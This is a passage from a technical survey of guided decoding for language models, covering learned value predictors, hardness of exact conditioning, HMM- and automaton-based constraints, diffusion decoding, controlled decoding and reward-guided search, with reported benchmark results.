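A learned predictor can generalise across prefixes. SHIM, the system of Özgü and colleagues, trains one much as FUDGE does, but with better inputs. The base model writes 1,000 texts without a mask, and a parser labels each valid or invalid. The predictor's inputs are the state of the parser, the part of the current symbol already written, and the candidate token. A logistic regression on these features multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that the mask allows, so the output stays valid.

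Özgü and colleagues used Mistral-7B to compare the methods on 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas. They limited ASAp to 100 samples per grammar because it takes a lot of computation.

| Method | Average KL divergence from the target | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

With so few samples, ASAp was further from the target than plain masking on 11 of the 14 grammars. On a full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to write one text. SHIM took a few seconds and came closer to the target than masking on three of four database queries, all except the one that joins two tables.

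SHIM needs a new predictor for each grammar and each base model. Its training also depends on the base model writing valid texts unaided. If only one in a million of the model's texts is valid, 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain no positive example. The comparison doesn't test such cases, because Özgü and colleagues measured KL divergence on the valid texts among 1,000 ordinary samples, which requires a grammar that the model satisfies fairly often.

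### Exact values would count solutions

Could a program compute the values instead of learning them? In general it can't do so efficiently, even for the simplest possible base model. Suppose the model writes $n$ bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The constraint is a logical formula $\varphi$ with $n$ variables, and the text is valid if its bits, read as true and false, make the formula true. Checking a finished text is easy. All $2^n$ texts are equally likely, so the value before the first bit is

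$$V(s_0) = \frac{\#\varphi}{2^n},$$

where $\#\varphi$ is the number of satisfying assignments, meaning the ways of choosing the variables that make the formula true.

Five of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula "($x_1$ or $x_2$) and ($x_1$ or $x_3$)", so the initial value is 5/8. Every ending works if $x_1$ is 1, but only one in four works if $x_1$ is 0. The exact rule therefore starts with 1 four times out of five. A program can list all the cases for three variables, but not for 300.

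Counting the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula is the standard example of a #P-complete problem. It is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any other problem whose solutions a program can check quickly. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would also determine whether a formula has any solution, which would prove that P equals NP.

A sampler can't avoid this difficulty by computing the steered probabilities without the values. Under the exact rule, every satisfying text has probability $1/\#\varphi$, so multiplying the token probabilities along any one of them and taking the reciprocal gives the count. Approximation doesn't remove the difficulty either. Rollouts can estimate a value to within, say, 0.01, but that isn't accurate enough to distinguish a formula with one solution among $2^{100}$ assignments from a formula with none. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor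 of two would distinguish them, so computing one is at least as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution. Weng and colleagues note that such probabilities are often provably hard even to approximate for autoregressive models. Masking is also hard for arbitrary formulas, because the mask depends on whether any solution remains.

Masking is easy with grammars, but exact values are still hard to compute. Nie and colleagues prove that the computation is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as brackets within brackets. This holds even if the base model draws each token independently of the ones before it. The result concerns the worst case, but for short bracket strings and finite lists of JSON strings, they computed exact values and removed nearly all of the distortion.

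Neural language models also make efficient summation harder, because it depends on many prefixes sharing the same future, which a program can calculate once and reuse. As Park and colleagues point out, the probability of the last token in such a model can depend on every token before it. Two prefixes that leave the parser in the same state can therefore have different continuation probabilities.

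### Replacing the base model with one that a program can sum over

*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) introduces GeLaTo, which avoids both obstacles by computing the values with a simpler model and restricting the constraint to keywords. The base model still proposes the tokens. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduces Ctrl-G, which extends this method to any constraint that a finite automaton can check.

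The simpler model is a hidden Markov model (HMM), as in TRACE. At each position, the HMM is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and that state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. Developers fit the HMM by sampling texts from the base model and making those texts as probable as possible under the HMM, which also minimises the KL divergence of the base model from the HMM. Fitting doesn't require knowing the constraint, so the same HMM can be used for all later constraints, whereas FUDGE needs a new predictor for each attribute.

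A finite automaton reads a text one token at a time and stores only its current state. To check that a text contains "gets cold", it needs three states: no progress, "gets" just read, and phrase found. The text is valid if the automaton ends in the third state. Developers can combine automata to require several phrases, either of two phrases, or the absence of a phrase.

Together, the hidden state and the automaton state contain everything that matters for the rest of the text. Let $W_t(u,q)$ be the probability that the HMM will produce a valid text when it is in hidden state $u$ and the automaton is in state $q$ after $t$ tokens. At the maximum length $T$, $W_T(u,q)$ is 1 if $q$ is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. A program then works backwards:

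$$W_t(u,q) = \sum_{u'} p(u' \mid u) \sum_z p(z \mid u')\, W_{t+1}\big(u', \delta(q,z)\big),$$

where $\delta(q,z)$ is the automaton's state after it reads token $z$ in state $q$. This technique is called dynamic programming. It solves each combination of states once, however many texts lead there. With $H$ hidden states and $m$ connections between automaton states, the total work is proportional to $T m H^2$, although the number of possible texts grows exponentially with $T$.

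During generation, the program uses the prefix to work out how probable each hidden state is, and averages $W$ with those weights:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \sum_u p(u \mid s_t)\, W_t(u, q_t).$$

It does this for every candidate token and multiplies the results by the base model's probabilities.

An example with a single hidden state shows how this differs from masking. Suppose every token has a 10% chance of being a required keyword. If 20 more tokens follow the current one, writing the keyword now has a value of 1 and writing something else has a value of $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$, so the keyword's odds rise by a factor of only 1.14. With two tokens to follow, writing something else has a value of 0.19 and the factor is 5.3. At the last position, the keyword is the only option. A mask would leave the probabilities unchanged until that last position and then force the keyword. When Zhang and colleagues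 asked for a sentence ending in "in the park", a masking tool attached the phrase to unrelated fragments, whereas Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

### An exact sum for an approximate model

As in TRACE, the values are exact for the HMM, and all the error comes from the mismatch between the HMM and the base model. Validity doesn't depend on how well the two match, because a continuation that the automaton can't accept gets a value of zero under any HMM. A poor match affects which valid texts the model generates.

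The number of hidden states limits how closely an HMM can fit the language model. GeLaTo's HMM for GPT2-large has 4,096 hidden states and Ctrl-G's have 32,768, or $2^{15}$. Since the future depends on the past only through the hidden state, the text before any point can carry at most 15 bits of information about what follows. That may be enough to predict whether a common word will appear, but a long argument or plot needs more.

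Zhang and colleagues tested whether the HMM's fit to the base model matters by running GeLaTo with HMMs from different stages of training. As the HMM gave higher probability to the base model's texts, the BLEU scores of the steered sentences rose.

The main test for both systems was CommonGen, in which a model must write a natural sentence that uses three to five given words in any inflection. For "car", "snow" and "drive", a correct answer is "the car drove through the snow". All systems in the table use GPT2-large. NADO is Meng and colleagues' improvement on FUDGE.

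| Method | Base model fine-tuned to use given keywords | BLEU | Sentences with all keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | yes | 24.6 | 47.0% |
| NADO (development set) | yes | 30.8 | 88.8% |
| GeLaTo | no | 29.0 | 100% |
| Ctrl-G | no | 31.5 | 100% |
| GeLaTo | yes | 34.1 | 100% |

The last row uses a different formula, for the case where the prompt lists the keywords and the base model has learned to use them. The base model is then much more likely to succeed than an HMM fitted to general text would predict, so GeLaTo takes a weighted geometric mean of the two models' next-token probabilities, with a weight of 0.3 on the HMM. It also uses beam search and keeps the sentence with the highest probability, so these scores measure the quality of the best sentence found and give little evidence about whether the system samples from the target distribution.

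GeLaTo's algorithm handles only keywords, and its work doubles with each additional keyword. Ctrl-G's general version runs more efficiently on GPUs, which made the larger HMM practical. The time it adds per token grows in proportion to the size of the automaton and doesn't depend on the length of the text.

Zhang and colleagues also applied Ctrl-G to a 7-billion-parameter model, TULU2, and compared it with GPT-4, then a leading model. The task was to continue a story or fill a gap in one, using up to three given phrases, keeping to a word limit, or both. For gaps, TULU2 saw only the text before the gap. The text after it was part of the constraint, so the HMM alone had to steer the story towards it. Ctrl-G met the constraints and got a quality rating above 3 out of 5 on 92% of continuations and 79% of gaps, against 56% and 24% for GPT-4. Human judges preferred GPT-4's prose for continuations,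 rating it 4.40 on average against 4.08, but Ctrl-G scored higher for gaps, at 3.67 against 3.44.

The comparison understates how well GPT-4 could have met the constraints. Every system generated 128 drafts per example, and the final answer was the most probable one. A program could have checked GPT-4's drafts and discarded the invalid ones, which is ordinary rejection sampling. With success rates between 20% and 60%, that would probably have closed much of the gap.

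*Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) used Ctrl-G during reinforcement learning to make a model try reasoning that contains chosen phrases. It fits the HMM once, to the model before training, and reuses it for every constraint. The model changes during training, so the values describe an increasingly outdated version of it.

### Asking a language model about the ending

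Automata can't check whether a reply is rude. In *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation*, Tu, Yavuz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to check such constraints without any training. They describe the constraint in words, for example "This will be a sentence with these concepts: run team field drill", and measure the probability the model assigns to that description after the unfinished text. The score $R$ is the logarithm of this probability divided by the length of the description. They then add $\lambda R$ to each candidate's log-probability. If the keyword is "snow", "winter" can then score higher than "summer" even though the base model gives "summer" a higher probability.

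This score measures how well a description fits a text and changes with the wording, so it does not estimate the probability of success. It can still be useful if it ranks promising prefixes above unpromising ones. Tu and colleagues tested this on pairs of texts, one from a sentence with all the keywords and one from a sentence without them. Models usually ranked complete sentences correctly. Accuracy dropped sharply on prefixes that differed only in their last word, though many open models still exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The test itself may account for part of the drop, because a prefix from a sentence that missed a keyword could have continued differently and included it.

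Even these weak rankings helped. On CommonGen, the average share of keywords that appeared in the text rose from 89.4% with beam search to 97.6% for Falcon-40B-Instruct, and from 93.8% to 95.2% for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. The program also added the keywords to the list of candidates at every step, which may account for some of the gain. When the task was to avoid toxic continuations, the average maximum toxicity of Falcon-7B-Instruct fell from 0.371 to 0.287. Prompting is most attractive for constraints like toxicity, since an automaton can already guarantee that keywords appear.

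### Diffusion models fill in many positions at once

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and, at each step, predict a token for every blank at once rather than writing from left to right. The sampler keeps some of the predictions, blanks out the rest and repeats. Within a step, the predictions for different positions are independent, so ordinary masking of invalid tokens fails. If the text has to be a number, both "1." and ".1" are valid, but a sampler that chooses each position separately can combine them into "..".

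The same independence makes exact summation easy. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, run the backward recurrence with the diffusion model's own predictions in place of an HMM. If $p_i(z)$ is the predicted probability of token $z$ at position $i$, and $W_i(q)$ is the probability of a valid ending when the automaton is in state $q$ after position $i$, then

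$$W_{i-1}(q) = \sum_z p_i(z)\, W_i\big(\delta(q,z)\big).$$

Dang and Ermon's method is exact within a single step because it uses no fitted model there. An earlier algorithm, DINGO (2025), used an automaton to find the most probable valid text, and Dang and Ermon's method can also sample. They also use the constrained probabilities to decide which predictions to keep. Their program combines short stretches of text into longer ones in parallel, which cuts the extra running time from 114% to 4%.

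They tested the method on two models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. On a standard benchmark that required function calls in JSON, Dream's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.5% with the most probable tokens and from 22.3% to 69.0% with random sampling. On 4×4 Sudoku it rose from 36.4% to 92.4%, although the automaton enforced only the format and the given digits, not the rules about rows, columns or boxes. In an arithmetic game, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 100%, but there the automaton required a correct calculation that ended in the target number. The gains nearly vanished where format was not the main difficulty. On database queries, Dream's accuracy rose from 52.7% to 53.0% with the most probable tokens.

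Exact steps don't guarantee an exact result, however. In *Twist, Don't Tilt*, Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues (2026) trace the error to the model's changing predictions. Suppose a text consists of two letters, each a or b, and is valid only if they match. The model starts with either letter half the time. After an a it writes a second a 10% of the time, and after a b it writes a second b 40% of the time. Of the valid texts it would write unaided, 20% are therefore "aa". But before the first letter is fixed, the model can only predict the second by averaging over both possible first letters, which gives a 35% chance of an a. An exact draw from these predictions, restricted to matching letters, produces "aa" 35% of the time. If the sampler then keeps the first letter and blanks out the second, the model updates its prediction for the second letter, but the first was already chosen using the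 old prediction.

The telescoping proof works only if the intermediate values cancel. Here they generally don't, because the program computes the value of each intermediate text twice, using the predictions from before and then after the latest tokens were fixed, and gets different results. Thimmaiah and colleagues prove that the final distribution is off by the product of the ratios between these paired results. Dang and Ermon's method already computes the sums needed for the ratios, so the TWISTER system can use the ratios to reweight several drafts that it generates in parallel, a sequential Monte Carlo method.

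## Controlled decoding and the expected reward of a dialogue reply

Developers usually score the helpfulness of a chatbot's reply with a reward model, because no automaton can check it. A reward model is a network trained on pairs of replies to give the one people preferred a higher score. It scores only finished replies, so controlled decoding, which Mudgal and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a second network to estimate the value function for that score.

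### An objective for each token

The method treats every token as a small optimisation problem. At prefix $s$, the steered model may choose any next-token distribution $\mu$, and its score is

$$J_\lambda(\mu; s) = \lambda\Big(\sum_z \mu(z \mid s)\,V(sz) - V(s)\Big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The bracket is the advantage, the average rise in value from drawing the next token from $\mu$. It is zero for the base model because of the averaging law. The second term is the cost of departing from the base model at this step, and the guidance strength $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. The unique best choice is

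$$\mu^*(z \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi(z \mid s)\,e^{\lambda V(sz)}.$$

The proof is the earlier one for whole texts, with tokens in place of texts and $1/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

The exponential rule depends on differences between values, whereas the exact rule for constraints depends on their ratios. If two tokens have values of 0.01 and 0.02, the exact rule doubles the odds of the second relative to the first, but the exponential rule with $\lambda = 5$ raises them by only 5%. Differences make more sense for a helpfulness score, which has no natural zero.

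With exact values, steering this way can't lower the expected reward. The changes in value along a reply add up to its final reward minus $V(s_0)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r(y)] - V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu} \sum_t \big(V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})\big).$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the advantages at the prefixes the steered model visits. None of these advantages is negative, because moving probability towards higher-value tokens never lowers the average value of the next token.

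The rule can still fall short of the best trade-off for whole replies, because $V$ is calculated as if the base model writes everything after the next token, although steering will continue. Q♯ aims to correct this. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is more restrictive, but they still compare methods by reward and KL divergence over whole replies, which favours competing methods that optimise that trade-off directly.

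### Learning from the final reward or from the next step

CD-FUDGE, the first way to train the value network, is the regression on final rewards that FUDGE introduced. CD-Q, the second, uses the averaging law as a source of training targets. For each prefix in a training text, the target is

$$v_t = \begin{cases}\sum_z \pi(z \mid s_t)\,V_\theta(s_t z) & \text{if the text is unfinished,}\\ r(y) & \text{at the end.}\end{cases}$$

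Training moves $V_\theta(s_t)$ towards $v_t$, treating $v_t$ as a fixed number even though it comes from the same network. Learning from one's own later estimates is called bootstrapping. The Q in CD-Q is reminiscent of DQN, a game-playing algorithm that takes the maximum over next moves, but CD-Q's target is still the average under the base model.

CD-FUDGE and CD-Q make different errors. Suppose a reply will pass a yes-or-no check with probability 0.5, and the next token will move that probability to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chance. CD-FUDGE trains on a label of 0 or 1, which is right on average but has a variance of 0.25. A bootstrapped target based on one sampled token is 0.4 or 0.6, with a variance of 0.01. CD-Q averages over all the next tokens, so its target is 0.5 every time. But if the network wrongly estimates the two next values as 0.7 and 0.9, CD-Q's target is 0.8 every time, and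 more training texts won't help until those estimates improve.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that, in general, the bias of bootstrapping shrinks as the estimates improve, while its variance stays low. A robotics paper, *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), compared both methods for predicting whether a robot would complete its task. Bootstrapping made the predictions much more consistent over time, but the two methods were about equally good at telling successes from failures.

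The bias is worse for longer replies because the reward enters only at the end. If the values are stored in a table and start at zero, the first round of updates corrects only the last step and the second corrects the step before it, so a 500-token reply needs about 500 rounds before the reward reaches its beginning. A neural network can speed this up by generalising between prefixes.

Many systems mix the two kinds of target with a parameter, also written $\lambda$ but unrelated to guidance strength. At 0 the target is the next estimate, and at 1 it is the final reward. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied the common setting of 0.95 in reinforcement learning on long mathematical solutions. At that setting, the weight of the final reward shrinks by 5% with each token back from the end, so less than 1% is left after 100 tokens. They set the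 parameter to 1 for the value network and trained that network on rollouts before the main training. Together, these changes raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025), which builds on that work, also recommends 1 for value updates.

Bootstrapping looks better when a text is divided into fewer steps. In *TDRM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) treated each stretch of reasoning between blank lines as one step and took targets from one to three steps ahead. Their scorers improved the choice among finished solutions by up to 6.6% and tree search by up to 23.7%. They also added a length-dependent reward at each step, so the scores are not pure probabilities of success and the gains can't be attributed to bootstrapping alone.

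CD-Q can learn from existing texts by any author, as long as the base model's next-token probabilities are available, whereas CD-FUDGE needs rollouts from the base model. However, CD-Q has weaker guarantees. Mudgal and colleagues' convergence theorem covers CD-FUDGE, and for CD-Q they refer to a modified procedure that provably converges.

### Keeping the best of K blocks

Tokenwise sampling applies the exponential rule at every step, with one call to the value network per token. Blockwise selection uses the same network less often. The base model generates $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each, and the program keeps the one with the highest estimated value and repeats from there until the reply ends. If $M$ covers the whole reply, this becomes best-of-$K$, the common practice of generating $K$ replies and returning the one that scores highest. Best-of-$K$ normally scores the replies with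 the reward model itself, so it doesn't need to predict the reward.

Blockwise selection has no explicit guidance strength, but increasing $K$ has a similar effect. In the A/B example, with exact values and the opening as a block, the program keeps B unless all $K$ candidates are A. B's probability is therefore $1 - 0.9^K$, which is 34% for $K = 4$ and 88% for $K = 20$, compared with 85% under exact conditioning. A different pair of openings would need a different $K$ to match exact conditioning, so even with perfect values the method doesn't generally sample from the conditional distribution.

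For a reply of $L$ tokens, its KL divergence from the base model is at most

$$\Big(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\Big)\left\lceil \frac{L}{M} \right\rceil,$$

averaged over replies if their lengths vary. Choosing among 50 whole replies gives a bound of 2.93. Choosing among six candidates three times in a row gives 2.88, with only as much writing as six full replies. Selecting early saves computation because the program doesn't have to finish the bad openings. It also shortens the wait, since a user can start reading after the first block.

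### Longer replies and more helpful replies

Mudgal and colleagues first tested the method by using it to lengthen replies in Reddit conversations, with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the model. Length is a convenient reward because a program can measure it without error. Blockwise CD-Q with $K = 6$ produced replies about as long as those from best-of-50, at about the same KL divergence. Tokenwise steering with either value network increased length more for a given divergence than DPO and IPO, which fine-tune the model on preferences. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did far worse than blockwise CD-Q.

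The results for dialogue quality were more modest. The reward model was trained on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless replies, and a larger PaLM 2 model judged the steered replies against unsteered ones. Tokenwise steering hardly improved on the other methods. Blockwise selection raised the win rate substantially with both value networks, but neither matched best-of-$K$. For summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO but also fell short of best-of-$K$.

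A check of the value networks suggests why. Mudgal and colleagues counted how often each network gave the higher score to the reply people had preferred, using 1,500 pairs of finished replies. Random guessing would pick the preferred reply 50% of the time.

| Scorer | Accuracy on test pairs | Accuracy on training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 70.9% | 80.4% |
| CD-FUDGE | 62.9% | 63.2% |
| CD-Q | 63.1% | 62.4% |

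At the end of a reply there is nothing left to predict, so the value should equal the reward. The value networks were still about eight percentage points less accurate than the reward model there. They did no better on the training pairs than on the test pairs, so overfitting alone does not explain the gap. Mudgal and colleagues attribute it to noisy training data. They call good accuracy on this test necessary but not sufficient, since the test does not measure how well a network judges an unfinished reply.

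Combining rewards is simpler in controlled decoding than in FUDGE. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so a developer can add the value functions for two rewards without assuming that the rewards are independent. When the program selected for dialogue quality alone, the replies grew longer. Subtracting a multiple of the length value kept the length unchanged but lowered the win rate. The developer could adjust that multiple during generation without retraining.

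### Using the values with another model

Mudgal and colleagues applied the value networks to other PaLM 2 models without retraining the networks. Blockwise CD-Q matched best-of-$K$ for length on one model and for dialogue quality on another. It also worked on a model fine-tuned with DPO. At a KL divergence of about 5, half of it from DPO, this combination needed $K = 8$, while CD-Q alone needed $K = 32$. But choosing among four finished replies from the DPO model did just as well.

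So the old rankings were still useful after a swap, at least within one family of models. Steering causes a similar mismatch without any swap, because it leads to prefixes that the base model rarely writes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, therefore trained the value network in rounds. The first round used four base-model replies per prompt, and the next used replies that the first network had steered. GPT-4 preferred replies steered with the resulting values to the base model's replies in 77.5% of multi-turn dialogues. The later rounds also change what the network estimates, since the final reward of a steered text reflects how a steered model would continue. The new quantity may be more useful, but it is no longer $V$, and the per-token theorem doesn't cover it.

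### The highest of K noisy scores

CD-FUDGE did very badly in the blockwise length test, although its tokenwise results were good. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noisy predictions explain the failure. When they had both networks predict the length of finished replies, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than the other network's.

Choosing the highest score favours overestimates. Suppose 16 candidates are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error. The candidate whose error is highest wins, and its score is too high by 1.77 standard deviations on average. This average is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.27 for six and 2.25 for 50. Blockwise selection always keeps the top-scoring candidate, whereas in tokenwise sampling an overestimate only raises a token's odds, and other tokens can still be chosen.

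The overestimate does no harm if the candidates really are equal, but usually they differ. Let their true values have standard deviation $\tau$ and the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, both normal and independent, and let $m_K$ be the figure above for $K$ candidates. On average, the winner's true value exceeds that of a random candidate by

$$m_K\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}}.$$

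With 16 candidates and no noise, the gain is $1.77\,\tau$. If the errors are three times as large as the true differences, the gain falls to $0.56\,\tau$, and the winner's score is too high by nine times this reduced gain. Raising $K$ from 16 to 50 increases the gain by only 27% but triples the computation.

This may also explain why shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence in the dialogue experiment, where the longest blocks tested, 32 tokens, did best. Because the value function is a martingale, halving a block roughly halves $\tau^2$, the variance of the true differences. When noise dominates, the gain from each choice is about $m_K \tau^2/\sigma$, so it halves too. The program makes twice as many choices, so the total gain stays the same while the KL bound doubles. Mudgal and colleagues didn't try blocks above 32 tokens because the savings over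 best-of-$K$ would have disappeared.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared search guided by a value network with plain sampling. The search program generated eight candidate steps for every partial solution it kept, then used the value network's scores to choose which to continue. A problem counted as solved if at least one final answer was right. On the hardest MATH problems, search beat plain sampling by 7 percentage points with one final answer but trailed it by 24 points with 32. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the program had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

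Generating more candidates for the same number of kept solutions sometimes lowered the success rate. Independent, normally distributed errors of equal size wouldn't cause that, so real value networks probably make worse errors, such as consistently overrating certain kinds of wrong solution. However, the comparison favours plain sampling in one respect, because it rewards variety and doesn't require picking a single answer.

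One remedy is to account for uncertainty in the network's scores. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) uses a value model that can produce many plausible sets of scores for the same candidates. The program draws one set, keeps the top-scoring candidate, and repeats until it has enough candidates. A candidate with a middling but uncertain score can therefore still be kept. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) instead distributes computation unevenly, using more candidates for some blocks of a reply than for others.

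### Search over blocks of 4,096 tokens

Reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, are a new use for blockwise selection. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million solutions to competition problems. For each problem, four DeepSeek models of different sizes wrote 14 solutions. The smallest model then restarted each solution from four random points and wrote a new ending from each. The value model learned to predict, at every token of those endings, whether the answer would be correct, wrong or missing because the text ran too long. This is regression on final outcomes, as in CD-FUDGE, but starting from other models' text gives the value model a wider range of prefixes to learn from.

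The search keeps many partial solutions at once. The generator writes two continuations of each, and the program keeps the better-rated half. At the end, the program chooses the answer by a vote weighted by each solution's estimated value. Keeping half limits selection error because, with normally distributed scores, the top half averages only 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 256 averages about 2.8. The weighted vote also limits it, because many solutions can outweigh one with an inflated score. Searching brought no clear benefit when the program returned the top-rated solution instead of voting.

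Accuracy below is the average over four American school competitions from 2024 and 2025.

| Model that writes the solutions | Solutions per problem | Majority vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek, 14 billion | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

For the smallest model, a weighted vote without any search reached 43.2%, so more than half of the gain came from scoring finished solutions. The rest seems to depend on the values, because accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues selected blocks at random and kept everything else the same. They attribute the smaller gain for the 14-billion-parameter model to its solutions looking less like the training data. We can't tell from the table whether this is right, because the number of solutions also falls from row to row. On one of the four competitions,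 search with the 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.6%, while a majority vote scored 67.0%.

Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best out of sizes from 16 to 16,384, and smaller blocks lowered accuracy. Solutions averaged about 11,000 tokens, so the value model was used only about three times per solution and took less than 1% of the computation.

### KARL and the choice between two next steps

An agent acts in turns, so its work divides into blocks. *KARL* (2026), published by Databricks in March, describes an agent that answers questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. For one version of the agent, the developers trained a 4-billion-parameter value model to predict from an unfinished search whether the final answer would be right. The training loss covered only tokens that the agent had written, not the documents it had retrieved.

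At each turn the agent writes two candidates for its next step, such as two search queries, and the program carries out the one with the higher value. It runs many such searches in parallel and takes a weighted vote on their answers. The task in BrowseComp-Plus, the test used, is to find a single entity that fits several clues scattered over about 100,000 web documents. Accuracy rose from 59.6% for a single unguided search to 70.4% with 17 guided ones. The weighted vote again did better than an unweighted vote or choosing the top-rated answer.

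Voting among 17 searches would have helped even without guidance at each turn. *KARL* reports no test with random choices like the one by Wang and colleagues, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from using the value model during the search. A differently trained version of the agent reached 69.5% by combining the answers from 20 unguided searches. That comparison doesn't show which approach is better, because sampling error alone is about three points on 230 questions.

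Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues dropped the trained value model in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (November 2026). Instead, an ordinary language model reads four or eight proposed actions and picks the one most likely to make progress, and the agent carries out only that action. Accuracy on long tasks in a computer terminal rose by 5 to 10%. Choosing between only two actions, as KARL does, made hardly any difference here.

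The selector doesn't need explicit values. Bhandari and colleagues prove that the steered agent does at least as well as the original if the chosen actions have a non-negative advantage on average over the situations the steered agent encounters. This is the sum of advantages from controlled decoding, applied to turns instead of tokens. But the selectors in these experiments were stronger agents than the models they guided, solving 82% and 88% of the tasks on their own, while the guided models started from 47% and 73%. The selector also has to read every proposal at every turn, and the researchers regard the method as closer to a thought experiment than a practical tool, given the resources it currently requires.

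## ARGS and reward models applied to unfinished text

ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search; Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) needs only a reward model, whereas training a value network also takes a large number of sample texts. A reward model returns a number for any string, finished or not. ARGS adds a candidate token to the prefix, scores the result with the reward model, and treats that score as a guide to the finished reply.

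### A score for every candidate token

Let $R(sz)$ be the reward model's score for prefix $s$ followed by token $z$. ARGS takes the $k$ most probable tokens under the base model and ranks them by

$$\log \pi(z \mid s) + \lambda\, R(sz).$$

The greedy version of ARGS picks the highest-scoring token, and the stochastic version samples tokens in proportion to their exponentiated scores. This sampling rule is the exponential rule of controlled decoding with the reward model $R$ in place of the value function $V$. $R$ is trained to score complete answers, while $V$ is the expected reward of the finished answer given its beginning, so the two can differ widely on unfinished text. For example, "That depends on a few things" is a poor answer if the reply stops there, but it may be the start of an excellent one.

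Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS with a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on the preferred replies in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. With $\lambda = 1.5$ and ten candidates per token, greedy ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. The same reward model guided the decoding and measured the gain, so the gain is weak evidence of better quality. GPT-4 judged ARGS at least as good as greedy decoding on 64% of 300 prompts, but at least as good as ordinary top-$k$ sampling on only 54%. Both percentages count ties in favour of ARGS, so the second doesn't establish an advantage over top-$k$ sampling.

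Raising $\lambda$ increased the reward up to a point and then lowered it. Khanov and colleagues suspect that strong steering favours tokens that raise the score immediately but make the rest of the reply worse. On a second dataset, ARGS reached a reward of 5.98, compared with 5.88 for a model fine-tuned with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and 5.65 for one fine-tuned with DPO. Steering a 2.7-billion-parameter model made generation 1.9 times slower. Researchers still use ARGS as a token-level baseline, for example in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026).

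### Reward-augmented decoding trains on every prefix

A few months before ARGS, Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, had used almost the same formula with a differently trained scorer. Their network learns from texts with a label between 0 and 1, such as how toxic a comment is, and it has to predict the label from every prefix. For a text of $T$ tokens the loss is

$$\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\big(R(s_t) - r(y)\big)^2}{T(T+1)/2}.$$

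This is FUDGE's training scheme with squared error and more weight on later prefixes. In a 20-token text, the second half carries 74% of the weight. If all training texts have the same length, the ideal prediction for a prefix is still the average label of the texts that begin with it. When lengths vary, shorter texts count more in this average because the divisor grows with the square of the length. A ten-token text counts almost four times as much as a 20-token text with the same opening. The average also reflects how the people who wrote the comments continued the prefix, not how the base model would.

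The scorer still reduced toxicity well. For each prompt, Deng and Raffel sampled 25 continuations from GPT-2 Large and recorded the highest toxicity score. The average of these maxima fell from 0.384 to 0.183 at $\lambda = 50$ with 20 candidates per token, while perplexity rose only from 11.3 to 13.1. Quark, which fine-tunes the model, reached 0.196 at a perplexity of 12.5. As with FUDGE, some of the fluency comes from the short candidate list, since perplexity was 17.6 with 50 candidates.

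The scorer processes text strictly from left to right, so a program can cache its computation on the prefix and process only the new token. Steering LLaMA-65B with a small scorer added about 3% to the computation, but it was less effective than steering GPT-2 Large. At $\lambda = 100$, the toxicity measure was 0.232 for LLaMA-65B and 0.148 for GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel attribute this difference to LLaMA and the scorer using different tokenizers.

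### What preference training leaves open

Reward models like the one in ARGS learn from pairs of finished texts. Let $y^w$ be the text people preferred and $y^l$ the other one. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss,

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(y^w) - R(y^l)\big),$$

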